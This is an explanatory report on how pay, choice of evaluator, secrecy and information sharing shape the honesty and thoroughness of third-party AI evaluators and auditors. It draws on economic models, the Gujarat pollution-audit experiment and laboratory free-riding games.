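*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal for a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must use private regulators to show that they meet those targets. A private regulator has more power than today's evaluators because it can penalise a company, but it faces the same choice about how much to spend on testing.

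Each regulator makes that choice first. A thorough regulator gives up one unit of profit to pay for skilled staff and good tools, and in the main example it catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A cheap regulator catches nobody. Two AI companies then race to develop a new system, and each can see what kind of regulator it has before deciding whether to take safety precautions. Skipping them makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that destroys its gains. A company caught skipping them has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or adaptive, taking precautions only when its regulator is thorough.

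The government can't tell thorough regulators from lax ones. Suppose it pays all of them a flat fee of 1.2 units per company. Being thorough costs one unit more, so a thorough regulator keeps 0.2 while a lax one keeps 1.2. Raising the fee to 5 or 50 leaves the same gap, so regulators would still earn more by being lax.

Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. With a bounty incentive, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. With a vigilant incentive, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows what each regulator ends up with under their formulas when the payment is 1.2.

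| How the companies behave | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: cheap regulator | Vigilant: thorough regulator | Vigilant: cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Adaptive | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of being thorough even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would, giving regulators a reason to improve their methods. But adaptive companies would notice the improvement and start taking precautions, leaving the regulators with nobody to catch and no income. Regulators who foresee this never invest, and a larger bounty doesn't change that. If less thorough regulators occasionally catch someone, a larger bounty makes things worse. The companies that misbehave are the ones with less thorough regulators, so those regulators collect the bounty.

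Bova and colleagues add that a reputation system can work like a bounty if regulators win future business by exposing companies. This seems to contradict the effort model, in which rewarding the finder could get evaluators to search the optimal amount. But the flaw in the effort model exists whether or not anyone looks for it, whereas companies in the regulatory market stop misbehaving when they expect someone to look. A finder's reward therefore suits accidental flaws, which most real bug bounties pay for, better than deliberate corner-cutting.

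The vigilant incentive works on adaptive companies because it pays for the deterrent. A thorough regulator keeps its payment when the companies behave well, while a cheap one loses it when they don't. Being thorough pays off if

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²),

where g is the government's payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of cheap and thorough regulators without it, and p_l is the chance that a cheap regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the regulator has two companies to catch. With the values above, the payment has to be more than 1. If a cheap regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to be more than 1.33, since cheap regulators would lose their payment less often.

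Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend, over time, to copy their more successful peers. The regulators ended up cheap under bounties, while many, but not all, became thorough under vigilant incentives. One reason not all did is that if the companies happen to become always safe, a cheap regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

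Paying regulators more makes them more thorough, but the benefit to society eventually falls. If the payment were above about 2.8 units (1 divided by 0.6 squared), regulators would stay thorough even when companies ignored them, and would slow down some projects for which speed was worth the risk. A detection rate of around 60 percent gave the best balance in the simulation. Bova and colleagues use language models to illustrate the danger of overregulation. If the risk of disaster were about 50 percent and skipping precautions made companies four times as fast, the scheme would mostly do harm. That conclusion depends on assuming that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. They find that the scheme does much better if the harm to everyone else is, for example, a fifth as large as society's benefit from having the technology sooner.

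### Who finds out what an evaluator missed?

Vigilant incentives rely on the government discovering every unsafe company that a regulator missed. If it discovers only a share x of the misses, a cheap regulator with adaptive companies keeps 1 − x of its payments on average, and being thorough pays off only if g is greater than 1/x. The government then has to pay more than 2 units instead of 1 if it discovers half of the misses, and more than 10 if it discovers a tenth. With the payment of 1.2 in the main example, it has to discover more than 83 percent.

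A fine could replace some of the extra payment, because deterrence depends on the total amount the regulator stands to lose. But Bova and colleagues point out that regulators may not want to join a market where one missed violation could ruin them. They also accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. That would take some of the same skills it was paying regulators to supply, although public incidents would reveal some missed violations without any testing.

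*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models and compares two ways of checking financial auditors, whose work raises the same problem. Under peer review, fellow auditors use their expertise to judge which audits look suspicious and then decide how closely to check each one. Government inspectors lack this expertise, but they commit to a certain amount of checking before the auditors start work.

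Peer review and government inspection can both make auditors more careful. Peer reviewers direct their effort to the likeliest failures, but they check less when they expect auditors to have done a good job, which weakens the threat of being caught. Government inspectors don't have this problem because they commit in advance to how much they will check. Gao and colleagues find that peer review is better only if the reviewers' hunches are accurate enough, and that higher checking costs favour committing in advance. A government with little AI expertise might therefore do better to announce that it will repeat a fixed share of evaluations than to wait for signs of trouble. It would still need testers who could find what the first evaluator missed, and such people are scarce in AI.

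### Choosing among honest opinions

In the regulatory market model, companies take whichever regulator they are matched with, but developers who choose and pay their evaluators can look for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns, as Andrew Freedman did, of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for developers' contracts. The warning also applies to proposals in several American states. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them under these proposals.

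Published results can be too favourable even if every evaluator is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, the seller of a financial asset can obtain ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Each agency is honest and right on average, but the ratings that buyers see are too high. The problem is small for simple assets, because the agencies mostly agree. It grows with complexity, because the agencies' ratings differ more and the seller gains more by choosing among them.

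Suppose that half of all AI systems have a certain dangerous flaw and that an honest evaluator misses it 25 percent of the time. Evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there, and their mistakes are independent. A developer hires one evaluator after another until one finds nothing, then publishes only that report.

| Evaluators the developer can try | Chance that a flawed system gets a clean report | Share of clean reports that are wrong | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
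|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 0.1% |

If a developer can choose which of five evaluators' reports to publish, a flawed system gets a clean report about three times out of four. A reader who doesn't know about the discarded reports would think that a clean report is wrong 20 percent of the time, but the true figure is 43 percent. If the developer had to publish every report, the five evaluators would almost certainly expose the flaw. Whether more evaluation makes readers safer or less safe therefore depends on who decides which reports they see.

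Shopping works in this example because the evaluators miss different things. If they all made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by trying a second one. Differences in method make several tests more informative than one when all the results are published, but they also make it easier for a developer who publishes only the best result to find a favourable one.

A developer of advanced AI can't currently try several evaluators with ease, because few organisations can do the work and each must negotiate access. That may change as the field grows. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, more competition between agencies makes ratings inflation worse.

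They also considered a system in which the buyers order the ratings, which removes the seller's power to choose. It reduces the bias, but it could cause the market for ratings to collapse, because buyers can free-ride by learning from ratings that others have paid for. Charging the developer, the one party with a strong reason to pay, solves the free-riding problem but creates the shopping problem.

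### When reputation fails to restrain an evaluator

The evaluators in the shopping example are honest, but evaluators that depend on repeat business may be tempted to slant their reports. Their usual defence is that if anyone found out, they would lose their reputation and therefore their customers. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro examined this defence in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an agency privately learns something about an investment's quality and offers the seller a rating, which the seller can buy or refuse. An agency that gives a good rating to an investment it knows is bad earns the fee, but its reputation suffers if the investment fails.

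Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw in an AI system. It will earn $1 million if it stays silent and nothing if it reports the flaw. If the flaw later causes a public incident and people trace the omission to the evaluator, it will lose future business worth $5 million. The evaluator earns more by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. At 10 percent, for example, it expects to lose $500,000, half of what it gains. Concern for reputation therefore gives evaluators the least reason to report flaws that rarely cause incidents, even when those flaws would do great damage.

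Bolton and colleagues concluded that credit rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, because sellers will then pay more for a good one. Inflation is also more likely in a boom, when fewer investments fail and inflated ratings are less likely to be exposed. Competition can reduce efficiency because it helps sellers shop around for ratings. All of these conditions could apply to AI, where demand for evaluation has risen quickly and few readers can judge a technical report.

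They recommended that sellers pay before they learn the rating, and that all ratings become public. The first rule removes the agency's reward for a favourable result on the current job, although the company can still go elsewhere next time. The second makes it pointless to shop for a better rating. OpenAI already follows something like the first rule, since its payments to outside assessors don't depend on the result. The second is less common in practice. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

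An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still faces some temptation, because it also values access to unreleased models, which a developer can withdraw after an unwelcome report. In the example, an evaluator that values continued access at $1 million faces the same choice as one that would lose a fee of that size. Donors' money may still help by funding other work, so that the evaluator loses less when a developer turns it away.

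### Influence over what a benchmark measures

A developer can also gain by changing the test. The benchmark model of Esposito and Zhang includes a proposition about this, Proposition 5, in which the weight of each question in a benchmark is

ω = ω⁰ + λℓa.

Here ω⁰ is the weight the question would have without interference, and ℓ is the effort a company puts into influencing the design. The value of a indicates whether the question favours the company, and λ measures how easily the designers give way. The company receives a reward, such as customers or regulatory approval, that depends on its score, and it bears a cost for its influence. It increases ℓ until the cost of a little more influence equals the extra reward.

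Companies will therefore try harder to influence a benchmark when more depends on the score and when its designers are easier to sway. A government that makes a benchmark score a condition for selling a model increases the incentive to interfere with that benchmark, unless it also protects the designers.

Esposito and Zhang don't write out how a change in the weights raises a score, but the simplest way to model it is to treat the score as a weighted average. Suppose that company A's model scores 90 on coding and 50 on safety, while company B's scores 70 and 80. If the two subjects count equally, B wins by 75 to 70. If A persuades the designers to give coding 70 percent of the weight, A wins by 78 to 73, even though the benchmark still marks every answer correctly.

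Esposito and Zhang think influence is more likely to work through the choice of questions than through their weights, although leaving a question out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A company might also influence which kinds of failure a benchmark omits, or when its makers retire it. Such bias would be hard to prove, because every benchmark has to omit something and its makers can usually give a respectable reason for their choices. The proposition gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Esposito and Zhang's pay data don't measure anyone's influence.

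### Randomised private benchmarks

Even a benchmark that no company has influenced can lead developers to train their models for the subjects it covers and neglect the rest. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues ask how an evaluator who knows only some of the important tasks can encourage developers to improve on all of them.

In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, then the developer trains a model and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set there could be important tasks outside it that the developer would wrongly neglect. The proof constructs a case where this happens, so it doesn't show how serious the neglect would be for a particular benchmark.

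The proposed solution is to draw a task at random from a private set after the developer has finished, so the developer has to guess what might come up. If its guess matches the tasks' real-world importance, its best strategy is to train for real use. The more its guess differs from their real importance, the more society may lose.

Suppose five skills matter equally, the evaluator can test only two of them, and the developer has ten units of training effort to divide among them. If a model's performance at each skill is the square root of the effort spent on it, a developer that knows which two will be tested will put five units into each, for a total performance of 4.5. A developer that thinks any of the five might be tested will put two units into each, for a total of 7.1. The evaluator gets a better result by letting the developer overestimate what it can test.

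That advantage wears off as tests are repeated, because the developer learns something about the private set in every round. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the damage, which depends on kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks in each round, t is the number of rounds, and N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks in all and eight per round, the limit reaches half of its maximum after 50 rounds. With one task per round, it reaches only 11 percent of its maximum in the same time, but a score based on one task is too noisy for comparing models reliably.

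The evaluator can counter the leakage by adding tasks in areas it has neglected, which it might discover through incident reports and users' complaints. Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to the 13,542 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers and simulated an evaluator unaware of four of them. Over 200 rounds, the gap between the developer's choices and what society needed grew without these corrections, but peaked and then shrank with them. The simulated developer was a formula, so the results don't show how a real developer would respond to hidden tasks.

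The model leaves out the cost of corrections and assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, though researchers were producing hundreds a year.

Secrecy could also protect an evaluator that wasn't acting in society's interest. In a companion paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that a private company that sells access or advice might shape its benchmark to favour paying clients. Like Esposito and Zhang, they recommend hiding the questions but disclosing the design, which in this case includes what the benchmark is meant to measure. That would make favouritism easier to spot, but it could weaken the incentive described in the first paper. In the example with five skills, if the evaluator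 announced which two it was testing, the developer would again train for only those two, even with the questions hidden.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, found another limit to secrecy by simulating a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, each representing a month, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Simple rules make the decisions in some runs, while language models play the developers, the funders and the regulator in others.

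Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's scores and how well the AI systems served customers who cared about the skills it tests. In the language-model runs, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its private version gave more credit to general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although the systems were no more useful to customers. Dave and colleagues set the difference between public and private versions by hand and didn't test whether real benchmarks differ in this way.

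### A simulated evaluator with paying customers

Dave and colleagues also used their simulation for a small study of evaluator capture, the risk that an evaluator loses its independence because its income comes from the companies it evaluates. They compared ordinary runs with runs in which the evaluator became a business. In the business runs, developers could pay to submit up to ten versions of a model per round and have only the best score count. Paying customers also got early information that moved their beliefs about a new benchmark's scoring 70 percent of the way to the truth. Some developers had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

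The simulated evaluator never misreports a score, but it changes the results by selling extra attempts, much as a client can by shopping among honest opinions. If a model's measured score varies randomly around its true quality, the best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Dave and colleagues had in mind Meta's private testing of 27 versions of a model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

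They measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two companies of equal size. In 30 rule-based runs, turning the evaluator into a business raised the index by 0.041 on average, which is roughly the increase when two companies go from an equal split to 64 and 36 percent. The reported p-value was about 0.20, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. In two runs with language models, the index fell by 0.019 and 0.039.

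The opposite signs might mean that language models respond differently from simple rules, but two runs can't establish that. If the effect were equally likely to be positive or negative in each run, both would be negative a quarter of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval based on the two results runs from about −0.16 to +0.10, which includes the rule-based estimate of +0.041. The concentration index also varies a great deal without any change to the evaluator, ending at 0.29, 0.41 and 0.53 in three ordinary runs with the same language model. The two pairs of runs shared the same random incidents, which removes some of this variation but not the randomness in the language model's decisions. Dave and colleagues write that "neither effect is individually established".

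When developers could pay for extra attempts, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008 in the two language-model runs. This is expected when only the best attempt counts, so it is more a consequence of the design than a discovery about evaluators. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average in these runs and cut the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points.

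## Controlled experiments on auditor pay and shared information

Controlled experiments can show what people do when their income depends on the company they are checking. Dave and colleagues' study could not test this because its simulated evaluator always reported its scores honestly. In a controlled experiment, researchers divide people or organisations into groups at random, change the circumstances of one group, and compare the results. The most relevant experiments are a field study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and several laboratory games in which players can learn from each other's results. None of them involved AI evaluators.

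### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, as in the developer-pays arrangement for AI. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards. For example, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

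*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits unreliable. Factories that admitted to paying for an audit reported an average price of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors must have been skipping some of the measurements.

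Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They listed 633 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that seemed to fall under the audit rule and assigned half at random to a test group. The rest formed a comparison group, where the old system continued. They then removed factories that turned out to be exempt, using the same criteria for both groups, which left 233 in the test group and 240 in the comparison group.

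| | Comparison group | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The factory | A central fund, with money the researchers had raised |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | Only at the end of the second year, for research | A random fifth of readings in both years |

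Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, testing for the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors in the test group knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. In the second year, their fees depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

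At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories in the comparison group, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41 percent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

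Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 percent of readings in the comparison group within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. In the test group, this gap was only about 5 points, roughly 80 percent smaller. Some false reporting continued there. For particulate matter, 39 percent of the auditors' readings were in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

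The new arrangement seems to have worked by changing how firms reported, not by attracting more honest firms. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year had clients among both test and comparison factories. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at test factories than at comparison factories. If AI evaluators behave similarly, an evaluator's record on donor-funded work may be a poor guide to what it does when a developer is paying.

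About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Factories in the test group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.41. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

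The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. They probably did so because an accurate report was most likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found emissions of up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where emissions were above ten times the limit. Where no authority can penalise an AI developer for a bad result, more honest evaluation may have less effect on how the developer behaves.

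The new arrangement made audits more accurate but not more common. Over the two years, factories in the test group filed 70 percent of expected audits and those in the comparison group filed 69 percent, even though the regulator could close a factory for not filing. Better incentives for evaluators may similarly have little effect on developers who decline to be evaluated.

### Why the effect of pooled payment remains unknown

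In the test group, auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid a higher fee from a common fund, checked through repeat measurements and later paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. For example, a factory that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one, even if a common fund pays. If an outsider chooses the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the factory can secretly pay the auditor for a good report.

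There is some evidence about individual parts of the package. The pollution levels reported by auditors in the test group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the accuracy payments mattered, but they began for the whole test group at once, so something else at that time might have contributed. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at comparison factories soon after the colleges had checked one of their other clients. Neither finding isolates the effect of the common fund.

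The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who had been making up readings would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about immediate profit would have kept the higher fee and continued to make up readings. But a well-paid auditor has more to lose from being caught, so the higher fee may have strengthened the effect of the repeat measurements.

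The fund also avoided the main difficulty with pooled funding for AI evaluation, which is getting companies to contribute. The researchers raised the money, and the factories in the test group paid nothing for their audits. The experiment therefore did not test whether companies would pay into a voluntary fund or some would leave their competitors to pay.

The repeat measurements resembled the inspection policy in Gao and colleagues' model, where a government commits in advance to a fixed amount of checking. They were also easy to arrange, because the colleges had the equipment and experience. The colleges did not compete with the auditors they checked, since they were licensed only for a different class of factory. Few organisations could do such checks in AI.

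Disagreements between two AI evaluators would also be harder to interpret. When a college repeats an auditor's chimney measurement ten days later with the same method, the two readings should be similar if both are honest. Two honest red-teamers can easily get different results, because one may think of an attack that the other does not. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to use the methods they expected the other to use, making both more likely to miss the same flaws. Accuracy pay of the kind used in Gujarat suits benchmark scores better than open-ended searches.

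Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300. They describe both figures as tentative, and the cost figure includes only part of what factories spent on cleaning up. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Free-riding on other people's results

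The auditors in Gujarat had no use for each other's readings, so the experiment did not test free-riding on findings. Laboratory experiments have tested this with games in which people learn from each other. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested the model by Keller, Rady and Cripps, in which a single success proves that a risky option is good. The 100 participants were recruited at a university in Sydney and played in groups of two or three, with six games per group.

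In every game, participants chose between a safe option and a risky one, and could switch at any time. The safe option paid 10 points per second. The risky option had an even chance of being worthless. If it was good, it paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds on average, which made it worth 25 points per second. The only way to find out was to try it, which meant giving up the safe points in the meantime. Games ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

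All players could see what everyone else chose and earned. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or worthless for everyone, so players could learn from each other's results. In the other half, chance decided separately for each player whether the option was good or worthless, so the others' results were useless.

| | Pairs, results not useful to others | Pairs, results useful to others | Threes, results not useful to others | Threes, results useful to others |
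|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing the risky option before a success | 82% | 59% | 84% | 54% |
| The same, in the range where theory predicts free-riding | 78% | 51% | 78% | 51% |
| Time with exactly one member testing | 20% | 63% | 8% | 50% |
| Average points per player | 1,031 | 1,236 | 981 | 1,420 |

The first row exaggerates free-riding, because players who can learn from each other's failures become pessimistic sooner and so have good reason to stop sooner. The second row allows for this by comparing players who had seen equally discouraging evidence. It covers the period when the chance that the option was good had fallen to between about 23 and 34 percent (36 percent in groups of three). Somebody playing alone should still be testing then, but players who can learn from others have a reason to leave some of the testing to the others. Players who could learn from others tested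 about a third less than those who couldn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Players who could learn from others also tested less early in the game, when the odds were still good enough to make testing the better choice whatever the others did. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these players meant to free-ride only when it was to their advantage but started too early. If so, real evaluators might also hold back in situations where, according to the models, they should test.

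Players who could use each other's results tested less but earned more, by about 20 percent in pairs and 45 percent in groups of three, though the difference for pairs was close to what chance might produce. Because luck has a large effect on points, Hoelzemann and Klein also calculated players' expected earnings in theory. Compared with playing alone, perfect cooperation would add 94 points per player in a pair, and free-riding players who take turns would still gain 67 to 70 of them. In groups of three, they would gain 93 to 100 of a possible 154. By these calculations, free-riding loses between a quarter and two fifths of the benefit of sharing, but every player still does better than they would alone.

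Players seemed to take turns. Those in pairs who could learn from each other switched between the options about three times per game, compared with less than once for the other pairs. They also evidently understood that their partner's results were worth watching, since eye tracking showed that they directed 39 percent of their glances at those results, compared with 13 percent when the results were useless to them.

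Participants played for about 24 Australian dollars on average, knew the exact odds at the start, and saw every failure immediately. AI evaluators know much less about each other's unsuccessful searches, so they have less to free-ride on, and they get credit for being first with a finding. Both differences probably make free-riding weaker than in the laboratory, but exactly how much weaker is unknown.

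*Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009), an earlier experiment, used a simpler game with two players and two turns. Each player chose between a safe payment and a gamble with unknown odds, and both saw the results of the first turn before choosing again. The safe payments differed, and each player knew the other's. The player with the lower safe payment gave up less by gambling, so it was usually clear who should test the gamble.

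Suppose the gamble in such a game pays $1 with an unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely at first. One try is then worth 50 cents on average. A player whose partner isn't gambling should gamble if the safe payment is below about 56 cents, because the result will help with the second choice. If the partner is already gambling, the player should gamble only if the safe payment is below 50 cents. A player with a safe payment of 53 cents will therefore gamble if the partner doesn't and free-ride otherwise.

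When only one player gambled on the first turn, the theory correctly predicted which one at least 96 percent of the time. But players free-rode less than predicted when free-riding was in their interest, and more than predicted when they would have done better to gamble. They also generally undervalued information. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), reports that mistakes lean towards too little testing, and that anticipating what the other player would do also has a significant effect. A shortage of testing therefore doesn't prove free-riding, because people may also test too little when they undervalue what they would learn.

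Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, reported a more hopeful result. Participants worked in pairs and chose how much effort to put into a project that might not succeed, and a success by either of them paid both. Some pairs shared one project while others had a project each, and only some could see their partner's effort. In theory, partners on a shared project should make less effort when each can see the other's, because a partner who sees a big effort fail will become more pessimistic and give up.

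Instead, people worked harder when effort was visible, and pairs with a shared project worked considerably harder than pairs with separate ones. Participants did become more pessimistic after failures, so they had not simply misunderstood the game. Brütt attributes the extra effort to people setting an example for their partners, which establishes a norm of working hard. Brütt also cites an experiment by Kwon (2020) in which groups kept testing longer than the theory predicts.

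These results differ from those of Hoelzemann and Klein, perhaps because the players were paid differently. In the Sydney experiment, players learned from each other's successes but were paid only for their own, whereas Brütt's participants had a common stake in success. Evaluators who publish separately and compete for credit are more like the Sydney players, while the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident together were closer to Brütt's pairs. If this explanation is right, a funder could reduce free-riding by paying several evaluators for a joint investigation and letting them see each other's work as it progresses.

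### Do larger groups leave more jobs undone?

All the games described so far involved groups of two or three, but many people can read a published finding. According to the standard theory of the volunteer's dilemma, a job is more likely to go undone in a larger group.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the prediction with groups of different sizes. As expected, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But the larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

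The two findings are compatible because a larger group has more potential volunteers. In the earlier example, where volunteering costs a quarter of its benefit, the theory predicts that each member of a group of ten will volunteer 14 percent of the time. At 17 percent, the group would fail no more often than a group of four, and at any higher rate it would do better. The prediction that larger groups do worse therefore depends on people volunteering less by almost exactly the amount the theory specifies.

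Goeree and colleagues explained their results with a model in which people's choices are partly random. In a large group, where each person should rarely volunteer, a few impulsive volunteers are enough for the task to get done. Goeree and colleagues also found that some participants were much more willing to volunteer than others, as Bergstrom and colleagues did in their experiment with unlucky group members.

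*Yes, I'll do it* (2019) describes an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people who played the game only once. The share who volunteered did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. In most versions of the game, people volunteered more often than the theory predicted and were better off for it on average.

These experiments give some reason to expect that neglect of cheap tasks will become less likely as the number of evaluators grows. They give less reason to expect this for expensive tasks, because an organisation's managers and donors have to approve the spending, so the random choices that prevent neglect in large laboratory groups would be rare.

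### How to run an experiment on AI evaluators

An experiment on AI evaluators would need a way to know what they should have found. Researchers could train known flaws into several copies of a publicly downloadable model and hire evaluators to test the copies. The planted flaws would serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat, without depending on a second evaluator's skill. They may be easier or harder to find than natural flaws, but this matters less when comparing groups of evaluators who are all looking for the same flaws.

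To test the effect of pay, the researchers could divide the evaluators at random. Half would work for a client who pays them, decides whether to rehire them, and earns more when the report is favourable. The other half would receive their assignments and pay from a common fund. Unlike in Gujarat, the fee would have to be the same for both halves. The researchers would also tell a random half of each group that they would check the reports against the list of planted flaws. Comparing the four groups would show whether payment from the common fund helps without checks, and whether checks help when the client is paying.

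The researchers should also record the evaluators' working hours and test logs, to distinguish evaluators who stop early and find nothing from those whose logs contain the flaw but whose reports omit it. More funding might help evaluators who stop early, but it would probably do little about omissions from reports.

Measuring the effect of sharing requires another random division of the evaluators. Half would see what others had found in the same model, including searches that turned up nothing. Following Hoelzemann and Klein, the rest would see findings about an unrelated model, so that both halves have the same amount to read. If the first half spent fewer hours searching but together found more flaws than the second, sharing would have saved effort without doing harm. If they spent fewer hours and found fewer flaws, that would be direct evidence of harmful free-riding.

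The main obstacle is the number of evaluators needed. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the share of flaws found from 75 percent to 60 percent would take about 150 evaluations on each side of a comparison, or 300 in total. The same 300 could be used to study pay, checks and sharing if these did not affect each other, but the reasoning behind the Gujarat package suggests that pay and checks do. Testing whether pooled payment helps more with checks than without them would take about 1,200 evaluations if the difference were also 15 points.

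Established evaluators are too few and too small for an experiment of this size, so it would have to rely on freelance testers and small tasks. That would show something about how individuals respond to pay and shared findings, but less about how an organisation behaves when it fears losing access to a developer's next model. To study organisations, a government or a large funder could randomly assign established evaluators to real models and vary who sees the early results, but with so few evaluators, it might take years to collect enough cases for a reliable comparison.

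## Evidence from bond ratings, joint company audits and bug bounties

Some markets for independent judgement are decades old, so they offer many more cases than AI evaluation does. The most relevant are bond ratings (where the agencies changed who paid them), joint company audits (where two firms check the same accounts) and bug bounties. Participants in these markets were not assigned at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a change than in the Gujarat experiment.

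### Why bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, called the issuer, usually knows more than the lenders about whether it will repay them. Credit rating agencies try to narrow this gap by grading bonds, usually on a scale with AAA as the top grade. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds, and for about sixty years the agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. Then they began charging issuers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

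Nobody has established why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Lawrence White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* gives four possible explanations, one of which is free-riding. High-speed photocopiers were becoming common in the early 1970s, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy a friend's rating manual instead of buying their own. When the issuer pays, copying doesn't reduce the agency's income, and the issuer benefits when more people see a good rating.

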